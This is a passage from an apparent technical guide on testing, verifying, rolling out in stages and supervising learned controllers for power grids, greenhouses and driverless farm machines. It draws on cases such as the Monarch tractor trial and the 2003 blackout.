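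The two-layer policy with the filter survived every outage run. The filter blocked only about one action in every four runs, so the result is probably due mostly to the policy. Malik did not report an outage test of the two-layer policy without the filter, which would have confirmed whether this is so. The study also lacks a comparison with a controller that never acts, which would have been useful because a policy whose only other option is to disconnect a line may often do best by doing nothing.

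The transfer to a larger grid is weaker evidence than it looks, because every version lasted all 200 steps, including the plain policy, which had averaged only 164 on the grid it trained on. The larger grid was evidently an easier test, and Malik reports tests with forced outages only on the small grid. A more demanding test would repeat those outages on the larger, unfamiliar grid.

The paper also defines "filter alone" inconsistently, as random or simple actions with a filter in one place and as the plain policy with a filter in another. It gives the larger grid 118 nodes in one passage and 59 lines in another, too few to connect them all. The text still contains an instruction to insert the charts. The results justify testing a filter and a better policy together, but an operator should repeat the experiment before relying on the numbers.

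A greenhouse developer can run a similar transfer test by leaving January and February out of the training data and then simulating those months. Shi and colleagues similarly tested their New England voltage policy on ten outages they had left out of its training.

### Searching for the worst case

Random tests rarely find the most damaging combination of conditions. Operators can search for it by starting from an ordinary situation and repeatedly changing the inputs in whatever direction makes the outcome worse.

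In *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching*, Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues (2025) searched for the worst decisions of a neural network that switches off power lines to reduce wildfire risk. They trained the network to imitate an exact calculation of which lines to switch off, because that calculation takes more than 15 hours on a grid with 118 nodes, which is too slow for daily use.

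Their search solves

max over conditions [ min over generator settings (customer demand left unserved) ]

The outer part of the search chooses the demand and the fire risk on each line so that the network's switching does the most damage. The inner part then adjusts the generators to supply as many customers as possible. Without this step, the search would also count losses that a control room could easily have prevented.

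The team tested networks with up to about 10 million parameters (fitted numbers) on grids of 14 to 118 nodes. The search always found more unserved demand than random sampling did. To make the calculation manageable, the team simplified the physics in a way that can understate the unserved demand but not overstate it, so the true worst case is at least as bad as the one they found.

A search that finds nothing alarming is only mildly reassuring, because it may have stopped too early. If it does find bad cases, the operator should rerun them on every new version of the policy.

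### Proving a bound for every input

Formal verification approaches the worst case from the other side. It aims to prove that a network's output stays within a bound for every input in a chosen region, including inputs that nobody has tested. A very small network shows how this works. It has two scaled sensor readings, a and b, and its output u is the opening of a heating valve:

u = max(0, 2a − b) − max(0, a + b − 1)

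Many neural networks consist of thousands of such max(0, …) units. Suppose a and b can each take any value between 0.4 and 0.6, and the valve must always be open by at least 0.1.

The simplest method, interval bounds, works out the range of each part separately:

1. The value of 2a − b lies between 0.2 and 0.8, so the first unit's output does too.
2. The value of a + b − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so the second unit's output lies between 0 and 0.2.
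3. The lowest possible u is therefore 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, and the highest is 0.8 − 0 = 0.8.

The true range of u is 0.2 to 0.8, so the valve always meets its required minimum of 0.1. Interval bounds cannot prove this because they combine the first unit's lowest value with the second unit's highest, which no single input can produce together. The first requires a to be 0.4, and the second requires it to be 0.6.

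A tighter method keeps track of a and b by replacing the second unit with a straight line that never lies below it. For any z between −0.2 and 0.2, max(0, z) is at most (z + 0.2)/2. Putting a + b − 1 in place of z gives

u ≥ 2a − b − (a + b − 0.8)/2 = 1.5a − 1.5b + 0.4

The right-hand side is lowest when a is 0.4 and b is 0.6, where it equals 0.1. This is just enough to prove the requirement.

If the valve had to stay open by at least 0.15, the straight line would be too loose to prove it, and the proof would need two cases. When a + b is at most 1, the second unit outputs zero and u = 2a − b. Otherwise, u = a − 2b + 1. Both expressions have a minimum of 0.2 over the whole region, so the proof gives the exact minimum opening. But each unit that can be on or off may double the number of cases, and 30 such units could produce about a billion.

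Modern tools combine these methods by improving the straight lines first and splitting into cases only where necessary. One of them, α,β-CROWN, won the contest reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The contest awarded 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for a wrong one, because a false proof is worse than none. A tool can also run out of time without an answer, and an operator should treat that as a missing proof, not a pass.

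### How large the proofs have become

Proofs about neural networks in power systems have quickly extended to larger grids. *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis, 2019) covers networks that label a grid's condition safe or unsafe, on grids of up to 162 nodes. A year later, *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020) reached 300 nodes with networks that estimate the cheapest safe output for every generator. The worst violations that the 2020 proofs could not rule out were up to ten times larger than those that ordinary testing had found.

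The worst cases lay at the edges of the demand range used in training. Venzke and colleagues reduced them by training on a wider range than they needed to verify. Developers of controllers could likewise train beyond the operating envelope.

In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) worked with the full equations for alternating current, which include voltage and reactive power. Their largest grid had 793 nodes, and their largest network had three hidden layers of 250 units. They computed bounds during training and penalised the network for its worst possible violations as well as for those in the training examples. The table gives the voltage results for the largest grid, as a percentage of nominal voltage.

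| Training | Largest violation in 5,000 tests | Proven upper bound | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1% | 5,300% | 20 hours |
| With worst-case penalties | 5% | 35% | 28 hours |

A buyer who looked only at the tests would choose the first network. But its proven bound is too large to have any physical meaning, and mostly shows that the method could not analyse the network tightly. The second network has a usable bound, but 35 per cent is still far too much for a real grid, and Giraud and colleagues accept that it may have to come down before wide use. "Verified" here means only that someone has calculated a ceiling on the violation, so a verified network can still exceed its limits. The team ruled out overloaded lines completely only on the smallest grid, which had 57 nodes.

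The penalties also reduced accuracy. On the largest grid, the average match between the network's solution and the active power required at individual customers' nodes fell from about 90 to 85 per cent.

As the range of demand narrowed, nearly all the proven violations disappeared in one of the two designs, the one whose network predicted generator settings directly. An operator who cannot get a proof for all conditions may therefore be able to get one for a smaller range of operating conditions.

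All of these networks either label a grid's condition or stand in for an optimiser, and none controls equipment step after step. Proofs about a controller and its equipment together are harder because each action changes the next input. In the 2025 contest, the power-system networks had between 4,000 and 680,000 parameters, while a test problem on the stability of a small drone's controller had 275. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a 2026 tutorial, explains how to set up such proofs, including those that use barrier functions.

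### Why a proof cannot correct the plant model

A proof about a network covers only the network's arithmetic. In the valve example, it guarantees an opening of at least 0.1, but not that this opening will keep the crop alive. If scale has built up in the pipes and the valve delivers half the expected heat, the plants can freeze even though the proof is still valid.

The problem remains even when the proof includes the equipment, because the proof then depends on the equations that describe the equipment. In the drone problem, for example, those equations are a neural network fitted to approximate the drone's motion.

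The proof also covers only the chosen region and one version of the network. If a sensor reading reaches 0.61, the guarantee no longer applies, so the operating envelope should trigger the fallback. A developer who retrains the policy has to repeat the proof.

### Real hardware wired to a simulated plant

In the last test before installation, called hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers connect the actual control computer, with its network and safety filter, to a simulator that runs in real time. The simulator produces the signals that sensors would send and responds to the computer's commands. A grid laboratory can also include real protection relays, which may reveal conflicts between the relays and the policy.

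This test catches mistakes that software simulations usually miss. A policy might send a set point of 18 °C as the number 18 to a climate computer that works in tenths of a degree and reads it as 1.8 °C. Delays also add up. If a sensor reports once a minute, the data link and the calculation take 15 seconds, and the valve needs two minutes to open, the response can take more than three minutes. A greenhouse that loses half a degree a minute cools by about 1.6 °C in that time, while a simulator without delays would show no loss.

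Engineers should also unplug sensors, cut the network connection and restart the computer during a test run. Each time, they should measure how long the fallback takes to act and compare that with how long it would take for harm to occur. A small grower can run a simple version of these tests with a spare climate computer and a laptop that simulates the greenhouse.

The plant is still a simulation, so a wrong estimate of how fast the greenhouse cools will pass through this test unnoticed.

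### AI4REALNET's protocol

Developers choose different tests and measures, which makes their results hard to compare. AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic control, has written a common protocol. The progress report *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, published by CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, describes 62 indicators and 12 scenarios in total across the three sectors.

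The protocol uses software to imitate cyberattacks and equipment failures, then measures how well the controlled system recovers. This is more informative than counting the runs the system survives, because two controllers can both keep a grid running while one leaves it overloaded for hours. The protocol also measures operators' workload and trust, because much of the project concerns software that advises people.

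The progress report, which covers the year to September 2025, gives no scores for the indicators. It states that one agent, trained by imitation, outperformed reinforcement-learning agents and ensured "explainability and safety", but gives no supporting figures. RTE and TenneT are partners in the project. *AINETUS*, a presentation by the project's coordinator, Bessa, lists a planned integration of the software at RTE in April 2026 and further releases up to March 2027. For now, a utility can adopt the protocol's structure but cannot use published scores to choose a product.

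### Obstacle-detection tests for driverless machines

The tests above mostly concern decisions, but a driverless machine also needs physical tests of whether it detects people in time. In *Concept and Realization of a Novel Test Method*, Meltebrink, Ströer and colleagues (2021) describe an outdoor test stand they built for this purpose on a German farm. The first machine they intended to test was a driverless feed mixer.

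The stand moves a child-sized dummy, which reflects light and radar much as a person does, through the area a sensor is supposed to monitor. Meltebrink, Komesker and colleagues (2022), in *REDA*, report tests of 15 detection systems, including laser scanners, cameras, radar and ultrasound. The stand ran day and night, with a test every three hours and extra tests in rain or fog. Every six milliseconds it recorded the dummy's position and whether the sensor reported an object. Two scores follow:

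missed detections = points inside the area with no detection / all points inside the area

false detections = points outside the area with a detection / all points outside the area

These scores measure the share of moments in which the sensor missed the dummy. A missed-detection score of 1 per cent could mean that the sensor detected the dummy slightly late on every pass, or that it missed the dummy completely on one pass in a hundred. The second result is far more dangerous, so a buyer should also ask for the number of complete misses.

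The published examples come from one laser scanner. In fog with visibility below 200 metres, it reported objects well outside its set area, which would stop a machine for no reason. Of five kinds of weather, fog also shrank the area in which the scanner reliably detected the dummy the most, so the same condition can cause both false alarms and missed detections.

The scanner's detections matched the set area better with a reaction time of 80 milliseconds than with 320. At the stand's top speed of 2.3 metres per second, a dummy moves 18 centimetres in 80 milliseconds and 74 centimetres in 320.

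The stand's instruments can register dust, but a dummy crossing an open test area does not represent a person hidden by maize, so the maker of a field machine needs further tests. Testers can place adult- and child-sized dummies standing, crouching and lying behind crops of different heights, and record how much of each dummy is visible. For dust, they can drive the machine downwind of a working implement on dry soil, first with clean sensors and then with dirty ones. Animals need their own test objects because they differ in shape and height.

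A detection that comes too late to stop the machine should count as a miss. A tractor that needs 3.3 metres to stop at 10 kilometres an hour fails the test if it first detects the dummy at 3 metres.

Under the 3/n rule, a machine that detects the dummy in time on all of 300 passes through dust could still have a true miss rate of 1 per cent. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 passes without a miss in each condition. Few buyers can run that many passes themselves, so they should ask the maker for the number of passes in each condition as well as the percentage.

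To measure false stops, testers can run the machine for many hours in fields with no people or animals. If each machine makes one false stop every two hours, a person who supervises ten machines would have to deal with five an hour. Testers must measure missed detections and false stops with the same software version and sensitivity setting. Otherwise a maker could report few missed detections from a sensitive setting and few false stops from a less sensitive one, although no machine on sale achieves both.

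## Putting a controller into service in stages

Tests before installation cannot fully show how a controller will behave with real sensors, weather and staff. An operator can learn this at limited risk by increasing the controller's authority in steps, from shadow mode to advisory mode, then to closed loop on a small part of the equipment, then to wider use. The operator should write down the conditions for each step before starting, because a team that has already paid for a controller will be tempted to accept whatever results it gets.

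### From shadow mode to wider use

The table shows a plan for an imaginary greenhouse with eight compartments, where a learned controller chooses the heating set points. The numbers are illustrative.

| Stage | Evidence to collect | Move on when | Go back when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Proposed and actual set points, missing readings, proposals the filter would block | Records cover ten nights below −5 °C, and the grower has reviewed every disagreement above 2 °C | A proposal falls outside the limits and nobody can explain why |
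| Advisory mode | Proposals the grower accepts or refuses, with reasons, and the temperature an hour later | The temperature lands within 1 °C of the prediction after at least 190 of 200 accepted proposals | The grower judges a proposal dangerous |
| Closed loop in one compartment | Blocked actions, fallback starts, energy use and crop quality, compared with a similar compartment | The compartment stays within its limits all winter, and the fallback works in every monthly drill | The temperature breaks a limit, a drill fails, or blocked actions double |
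| Wider use | The same for every compartment, plus faults that appear in several at once | Add two compartments after each cold spell without trouble | The same fault appears in two compartments |

Most of these conditions count situations, such as cold nights, because three mild months would reveal little about frost.

Shadow mode tests the controller on live data but, like a replay, cannot show the results of the controller's choices. Advisory mode begins to show those results, although the grower filters out the worst proposals.

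Some tasks, such as a battery's response to a frequency drop, are too fast for advisory mode. For these, the operator can go directly from shadow mode to closed loop but give the controller very little authority, for example 2 per cent of the battery's power.

The person on duty should be able to return the controller to an earlier stage, with less authority, without asking anyone. Increasing its authority should require a second person's agreement. If harm could happen quickly, control should go straight to the fallback, not to advisory mode.

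### A staged trial of driverless tractors

Monarch Tractor, a Californian company, made electric tractors for vineyards. California requires an operator at the controls of a moving farm machine, so the company needed an exemption to test its tractors without a driver. In *Evaluation of Petition No. 596 to amend title 8 section 3441*, written for Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency, Berg (2022) describes the trial and attaches its conditions.

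| Stage | Supervision | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| One | A trained operator on the tractor at all times | 500 hours or one year, whichever is later |
| Two | An operator on site with live video and a remote stop, who checks the video at every alert and twice an hour | 500 more hours, with all four seasons covered by the end of this stage |
| Three | An operator on site who monitors the video | None, but Monarch reports every six months |

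Each move between stages also required a record free of close calls, incidents, injuries and accidents, and Cal/OSHA had to be satisfied with the data. The exemption covered three tractors at two vineyards and limited them to 5 kilometres an hour. Staff had to test the detection system every working day and drive manually if any safety feature failed. After an emergency stop in stage two, the remote operator had to speak to someone beside the tractor before it moved again.

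The conditions let Cal/OSHA end the trial immediately but did not provide for returning to an earlier stage. An operator who copies the plan should add that option, because people may hesitate to report a problem when the only formal response is to cancel the whole trial.

Cal/OSHA approved the trial in August 2021 and let Monarch count 500 hours of earlier operation towards stage one. Stage two began in January 2022. Inspectors visited the following month and found that workers had been removed from the field, although the trial was meant to test whether the tractor would avoid them.

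### How much trouble-free running is enough

The 3/n rule for clean tests, often called the rule of three, also works for hours in service. If events happen at a constant rate λ and the hours are independent, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). Setting this to 5 per cent gives the 95 per cent upper bound:

λ = ln(20)/n, or about 3/n

By June 2022 Monarch's tractors had run for more than 1,300 hours in two years without accidents, injuries or close calls, according to the company's chief of staff (Precision Farming Dealer, 2022). The upper bound on the rate of such events is therefore about one per 430 hours, which a tractor working eight hours a day reaches in 54 days. The true rate may be much lower, but 1,300 hours is too little operating time to establish that.

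There is even less evidence for running without a driver. Monarch Tractor's *Petition for Updated Regulations Related to Operation of Agricultural Equipment* (2021) reported 760 hours by mid-December 2021, before stage two began. If both totals count the same kind of hours, the tractors ran for at most about 540 hours with nobody aboard to prevent an accident. That puts the upper bound on the rate at one event per 180 hours.

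Showing that events happen less than once per 100,000 hours takes 300,000 hours of operation without an event. A fleet of 100 machines working eight hours a day would need 375 days, and the trial's three tractors would need about 34 years. A good machine could also fail this test by bad luck. If its true rate were one event per 200,000 hours, half the target rate, it would have only a 22 per cent chance of completing 300,000 hours without an event. After one event, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the same claim needs roughly 474,000 hours in total. The operator must not discard the event and restart the count at zero.

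Berg's April 2022 evaluation cites 590 hours of autonomous operation, with 40,498 detections of people and no injuries. It rightly concludes that the data set was "still too small" to show that the tractor was as safe as one with an operator at the controls. The number of detections is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because it leaves out anyone the cameras missed and may include many detections of the same person walking past.

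Monarch had asked for a general rule allowing driverless tractors. California's Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board rejected the petition by four votes to three, agreeing with Cal/OSHA that such a rule was premature. Monarch replied that approval would have reduced paperwork and that the ruling showed "there is more work to be done" under the trial, according to Precision Farming Dealer. The company also pointed to its tractors' speed limit and to safeguards that activated when a person came within 10 metres.

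The lack of data is partly due to the trial's design. Stages one and two together required about 1,000 hours, enough to show only that events were rarer than one per 330 hours. Agri-Pulse reports that Stavros Vougioukas, an agricultural engineer at the University of California, Davis, thought the trial was too restrictive and lacked clear criteria for moving to large-scale use. He also argued that some accidents would appear only after many machines had worked for a long time in varied conditions. Before a trial starts, a regulator or buyer should therefore calculate what it could prove.

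The exemption was due to last until August 2026, but Monarch shut down in April 2026 and sold its technology to Caterpillar, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This startup was supposed to revolutionize California's wine industry* (2026). An Idaho dealer that had paid more than $770,000 for ten tractors sued the company in November 2025, claiming the tractors could not operate autonomously. One vineyard owner said his tractors veered off straight paths and damaged vines. According to VinePair's *Monarch Tractors Promised to Save American Wine With AI*, co-founder Carlo Mondavi wrote that he had seen reliability problems on his own farm and wanted to fix them with new hardware, while the chief executive preferred software.

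These are allegations and personal accounts from other farms, where the tractors may have run different software, so they do not contradict the trial's safety record. But a trial that counts only injuries and close calls can miss a machine that does its job badly, so operators should also count smaller failures, such as leaving the row or stopping for no reason.

### When the hours are not alike

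A long record can contain very little evidence about dangerous conditions. Suppose a greenhouse controller runs for 150 nights without a failure, and only six of them are colder than −10 °C. Over all 150 nights, the approximation 3/n gives a 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate of 2 per cent a night. For the six coldest nights alone, the bound is 39 per cent. That figure comes from the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/6), because 3/n is too crude for so few nights. The grower should keep a separate count for each dangerous condition.

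Operating hours may also repeat the same conditions. A hundred tractors mowing similar vineyards in the same dry week provide much less evidence than a hundred independent tests would, particularly if they share the same software. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines how such dependence affects what testers can conclude from failure-free tests.

A falling number of human interventions is weak evidence too. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) argues that extrapolating this trend does not support safety claims for self-driving cars. On a farm, the number can fall because the machine has improved, because it has moved to easier fields, or because its operator has become less careful.

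### Near misses, component tests and simulation

Near misses happen more often than accidents, so they provide information sooner. The Monarch trial defined a close call as one where a person has to move quickly because the tractor seems about to hit them. A single close call could block the next stage, which gave the company a reason not to look for them. Members of the standards board also worried that workers at the two vineyards, who had no union, would be afraid to report hazards. An operator can reduce both problems by having the machine record its closest distance to every person, and by treating reports as data instead of reasons to blame someone.

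According to Agri-Pulse, John Shutske, a farm safety specialist at the University of Wisconsin, makes a related distinction between counting hours without an incident and understanding how the machine avoided one. If a tractor must stop at least 7 feet from a person, stops at 7.5 feet and at 15 feet both count as successes. Repeated stops close to 7 feet are a warning, but they don't show up in a count of incident-free hours.

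Component tests can reduce the hours needed by splitting the risk into parts:

rate of collisions = rate at which people enter the path × chance that the machine fails to stop

If a person enters the machine's path once every 100 hours and the machine fails to stop once in 1,000 such cases, a collision happens once every 100,000 hours. Showing that the machine fails less than once in 1,000 cases takes about 3,000 passes with a dummy without a failure, which is far less work than 300,000 hours in the field. The calculation also requires measuring how often people enter the path, and it underestimates collisions if the machine fails more often at times when more people enter. This may well happen at harvest, when more people are in the field and dust covers the cameras.

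Simulation can test a controller in situations that are too rare or dangerous to stage, and an engineer at John Deere told a California advisory committee that simulation could supplement field data. Simulated hours should be counted separately from real ones, because 100,000 hours in a simulator with unrealistic dust may show nothing about how the controller handles real dust.

Statisticians have a way to combine such evidence with hours in service. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) uses conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states a limited belief based on earlier evidence, such as "I am 80 per cent confident that the rate is below ε". Many detailed beliefs would fit that statement, and the method chooses the one that gives the least support to the claim. In the simplest case, reaching 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below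 p takes n event-free hours, where

n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

and θ is the initial confidence. Suppose the target p is one event per 100,000 hours and ε is one per million. With 80 per cent initial confidence, the operator needs about 173,000 hours instead of 300,000. With 90 per cent, about 83,000 are enough. A modest change in the initial belief therefore halves the work, so whoever checks the claim should ask what evidence supports that belief.

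### Updates, version control and rollback

Retraining changes the policy, sometimes in situations the developer did not mean to affect. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says it is probably infeasible to use data from earlier versions to support a reliability claim about learned software, because nobody can explain the models well enough. Operators can still use the older record to identify difficult situations, but they should not simply count its hours toward the new version's record.

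Frequent updates therefore leave little time to gather evidence. The Jiangsu voltage agent was updated twice a week, so each version would have been in service for about 84 hours. Even if a version had no failures in that time, operators could conclude only that failures were rarer than one per 28 hours.

Operators may also move the same version to a different setting. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) studies how to reuse evidence of failure-free operation when the new setting is no more dangerous than the old one. A grower might argue that this condition holds when moving a controller to a more sheltered greenhouse, but not when moving it from summer to winter.

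Under the conditions of the Monarch trial, the company had to report software upgrades to its neural-network computer. The conditions did not specify whether an upgrade restarted the count of hours, which any similar agreement should specify.

Version control means keeping every version of the controller and recording when each one was in use. A version includes the neural network, the scaling of its inputs, the filter's limits, the thresholds for handover and the software on the control computer. Restoring an old network with new input scaling could give it the wrong value for every temperature.

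Before a new version takes control, the operator can run it in shadow mode beside the current one and compare their actions. A controller that acts every half hour makes 17,520 decisions a year. If the two versions differ noticeably in 0.1 per cent of those decisions, a person has only about 18 cases to examine. Versions that agree on past data may still differ in a new emergency, so the new version should also repeat the forced-fault tests and the period on limited equipment.

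Rollback returns the controller to the last version that worked:

1. The fallback controller takes over, because reinstalling software may take longer than the time to harm.
2. Staff restore the complete earlier version and confirm that its files match the stored copy.
3. They run a short test with current sensor readings.
4. The restored version returns with reduced authority until staff understand what went wrong.

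The earlier version of the controller may no longer suit the site if someone has replaced a sensor or the season has changed. It may also contain a security hole that the update fixed. Staff should practise the rollback before they need it, and keep using the fallback if no earlier version is fit for use.

### The safety case

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It connects the test results, the limits and the service record to a specific claim. For the imaginary greenhouse, the claim might be that version 3.2 can set the heating in four compartments, at outdoor temperatures down to −15 °C, while losing fewer than one crop to frost per 50 winters.

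One argument for this claim could assume that the policy makes a dangerous mistake every winter, and rely on the separate thermostat to save the crop. The thermostat must then fail less than once in 50 times. By the rule of three, showing this takes 150 drills without a failure, or more than 12 years of monthly drills. A grower who writes out the argument before relying on the controller can notice this gap in time to run drills every week, install a second thermostat or make a more modest claim.

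Critics usually say that a safety case invites one-sided evidence, because its writer sets out to show that the system is safe. Monarch's petition was not a formal safety case, but it illustrates the risk. It cited hundreds of hours without an incident and claimed that the tractor's automatic stop "completely eliminates the risk" to workers who fall into its path. Berg called that claim unproven, and the inspectors' visit revealed the missing workers.

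An operator can counter this bias by paying someone outside the project to write the best case against approval and giving them every test result, including the failures. For each claim, the operator should also record what observation would disprove it and who will watch for that observation. For the thermostat, a failed drill would be enough to suspend approval until someone had found the cause and revised the argument.

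## Supervising a controller in operation

Once a learned controller is in service, its supervisor needs to be able to tell what it is doing, notice when it is wrong, take over in time, and reconstruct afterwards what happened. Managers can test staff for each of these abilities, but they tend to assume that staff have them because the screens and switches exist.

| Ability | Test | Sign of failure |
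|---|---|---|
| Know what the controller is doing | Pause a simulation, cover the screens, and ask for the current set points and what will happen in the next half hour | The answers describe a typical day |
| Notice when it is wrong | Mix wrong proposals into a training session without warning | The supervisor approves them |
| Take over in time | Run a surprise drill and time it from the first alarm until the equipment responds | The response takes longer than the time to harm |
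| Reconstruct what happened | Pick one of last month's actions and ask a colleague to explain it from the logs alone | The logs lack an input, the software version or a reliable time |

The tests should cover the night shift and the least experienced person on the rota, because a fault may well occur when the expert is off duty.

### The alarms that failed in August 2003

On 14 August 2003 a blackout cut off about 50 million people in eight US states and Canada, according to The Register (2004). It began in the area of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, whose alarm software had stopped working that afternoon. No learned controller was involved. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, the final report of the grid reliability body's investigation, gives the times:

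| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm software stops working, and nobody notices |
| 14:54 | A second control-room server fails, and support staff restart the system without learning that the alarms are dead |
| 15:05 | The first of three major lines touches a tree and disconnects |
| 15:08 | A full test after the restart could have revealed the alarm failure by now |
| 16:05:57 | A further line disconnects, after which the cascade is almost impossible to stop |

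The operators received no new alarms after 14:14, but they didn't begin to suspect the alarm system until more than 90 minutes later. Unaware that the three lines were out, they "took no action" that might have contained the outage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*.

NERC blames the blackout on decisions by people and organisations, not on the software. FirstEnergy had no routine check that the alarms worked, and its support staff had no formal procedure for telling the operators about a failure. The company had also let trees grow too close to the lines. *Causes of the August 14th Blackout*, the report of the official U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, also found that FirstEnergy lacked procedures to keep operators aware of whether their monitoring tools were working.

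A simple timer might have exposed the fault. NERC says scores of routine alarms would normally have arrived in those 90 minutes. If 40 was normal, an alarm arrived every 2.25 minutes on average, and the chance of 20 minutes without one was e^(−20/2.25), or about one in 7,000. Alarms come in clusters, so long gaps are more common than this formula predicts. Even so, a timer set to give a warning after 20 minutes without an alarm would have gone off at 14:34, half an hour before the first of the three lines was lost.

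A learned controller's monitoring can fail without anyone noticing. A safety filter that has blocked nothing all week may have had nothing to block, or it may have crashed. Operators can find out by sending a false reading through a test channel and checking that it passes through the whole chain and sets off the alarm on the supervisor's phone. A separate device can warn them if the test signal does not arrive. They should repeat the test after every restart.

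Supervisors also need a second way to see the state of the equipment. NERC suggests that a map board showing the whole system would have revealed the lost lines. It also says that operators would have been more receptive to information from neighbouring control rooms if they had known their alarms had failed. A greenhouse can have a cheap thermometer with its own display. Staff should verify the main screen's readings whenever someone's report contradicts them.

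### What TenneT tested with its operators

*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) describes an unusually thorough evaluation of GridOptions, the Dutch tool that recommends switching plans to relieve congestion. The researchers tested it in TenneT's control room with all eight of the senior operators who used it, one at a time. Each operator answered a questionnaire about trust and worked through 11 small tasks. Three returned for a second session, in which the researchers recorded them doing broader tasks and then asked about workload and ease of use. The researchers chose two of the three for their excellent results in the first session and the third for weaker ones.

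| Measure | Operators | Average score, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the tasks | 8 | 90 |
| Trust in AI tools | 8 | 69 |
| Ease of use | 3 | 92 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 3 | 0 |

No operator failed a task. Four needed no help, two asked a question about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often. As a group, the operators had little experience of AI tools and were neutral about relying on them.

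These are good results for the tool's design, but they are weak evidence of how well operators can supervise it, because the tool never gave them bad advice. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a more stressful situation might have produced different results. All three operators had a workload score of zero, which suggests that the session was much easier than a busy shift.

In the recordings, operators sometimes skipped the last step, opening the substation drawing to see the exact switching actions, because they already knew those actions. Skipping it saves an expert time, but the expert would miss an error that appears only in the drawing.

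A future test could include plans that look plausible but are wrong. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that operators miss fewer than one in ten of these would take about 30 bad plans without a miss, so eight operators would each have to see several. If each saw only one and all eight rejected it, the true miss rate could still be as high as 31 per cent at the same confidence level.

### Dividing the work between operator and software

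GridOptions offers plans and the operator picks one. A follow-up by Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, proposes that operators should also be able to direct the search. The researchers held two sessions in the control room, where senior and regional operators explained their reasoning aloud as they worked. The paper does not give the number of operators. The sessions showed that decisions depend on how much time remains and how uncertain the forecast is. As real time approaches, the forecast becomes more certain, but the operator has less time to act. The researchers therefore propose a different division of work for each period:

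| Period | Operator's part | Software's part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real time | Limits the search to one region and a few minutes | Finds a remedy quickly | One plan |
| Later the same day | Fixes the parts of a plan that look sound and weighs cost against risk | Recalculates the rest, then warns if new forecasts break the plan | A series of plans to adopt as conditions change |
| The day ahead | Compares forecasts that disagree | Tests each forecast's plans against the other forecasts | Several sets of plans, with no commitment yet |

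Suppose a line fails unexpectedly. The operator looks at the prepared plans, then asks the software for a new search that covers one further failure, stays within the affected region and takes less than five minutes. The software returns options with their trade-offs, and the operator chooses one.

An operator who has set the limits of a search is more likely to spot an answer that makes no sense. But the real-time version gives people extra work when they have least time for it, and Koster and colleagues have so far produced a design and a sketch of a screen, but no user test. The proposal also applies to an optimiser, whereas a frozen policy usually cannot accept a new restriction mid-shift unless its developers trained it to take such restrictions as inputs.

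### Measuring what operators know

Situation awareness is how well people understand the system in front of them. Researchers divide it into three levels, which are perceiving what has changed, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026) describes how Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, measures it in a simulated control room. Operators from four utilities took part. During each exercise, the trainer asked questions at all three levels and rated the answers from 1 to 5. The presentation doesn't report how many operators took part or their scores, so it is a source for the method but not for any conclusion about how aware grid operators are.

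The discussions with operators were more informative. Operators thought mainly about what to do next, which the awareness questions did not capture. They also struggled to manage alarms, particularly when moving between workstations. Fallon suggests using the same terms on every station and linking each alarm to a help page.

The laboratory plans to add a measure that needs no questions. Its software will record which screens an operator opens after an event and compare them with a recommended sequence:

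content accuracy = steps in both lists / (steps in both + extra steps + missing steps)

order accuracy = length of the longest shared sequence / steps in both lists

Suppose the recommended order for opening screens is alarms, grid diagram, generation, voltage, but an operator opens the grid diagram, alarms, generation and weather. Three screens appear in both lists, one is extra and one is missing, so content accuracy is 3/5, or 60 per cent. Two of the three shared screens are in the right order, so order accuracy is 67 per cent. The missing voltage screen matters more than either percentage. A skilled operator may also have a good reason for using a different order, so a trainer should discuss the record with the operator before marking it down.

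Published evidence on over-reliance among grid operators is even thinner. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) warns that persuasive recommendations could lead staff to depend on a system and gradually lose their expertise. The researchers work at RTE, the French transmission operator, and know control rooms well, but they report no experiment to support this warning.

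### Guidance for control rooms

In November 2024 NERC published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time system operations. It deals specifically with grid control rooms, while most guidance on AI covers all industries. It is advisory and does not add to NERC's mandatory standards. CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, published a technical brochure on the same subject at about the same time.

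NERC does not appear to have replaced the 2024 white paper, although newer documents cover parts of the subject. The guidance that CISA and its partners published in December 2025 covers logging and fallbacks in more detail, but it applies to industrial equipment of every kind. *Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) is addressed to grid operators who are considering AI. NERC's guideline of May 2026, described in Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline*, concerns data centres and other large consumers, not control-room software. A utility should therefore read the white paper alongside the 2025 guidance.

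### One person and ten tractors

Suppose one person remotely supervises ten driverless tractors, each tractor raises two alerts an hour, and each alert takes two minutes to handle. The 20 alerts take 40 minutes of every hour, which seems to leave the supervisor plenty of spare time.

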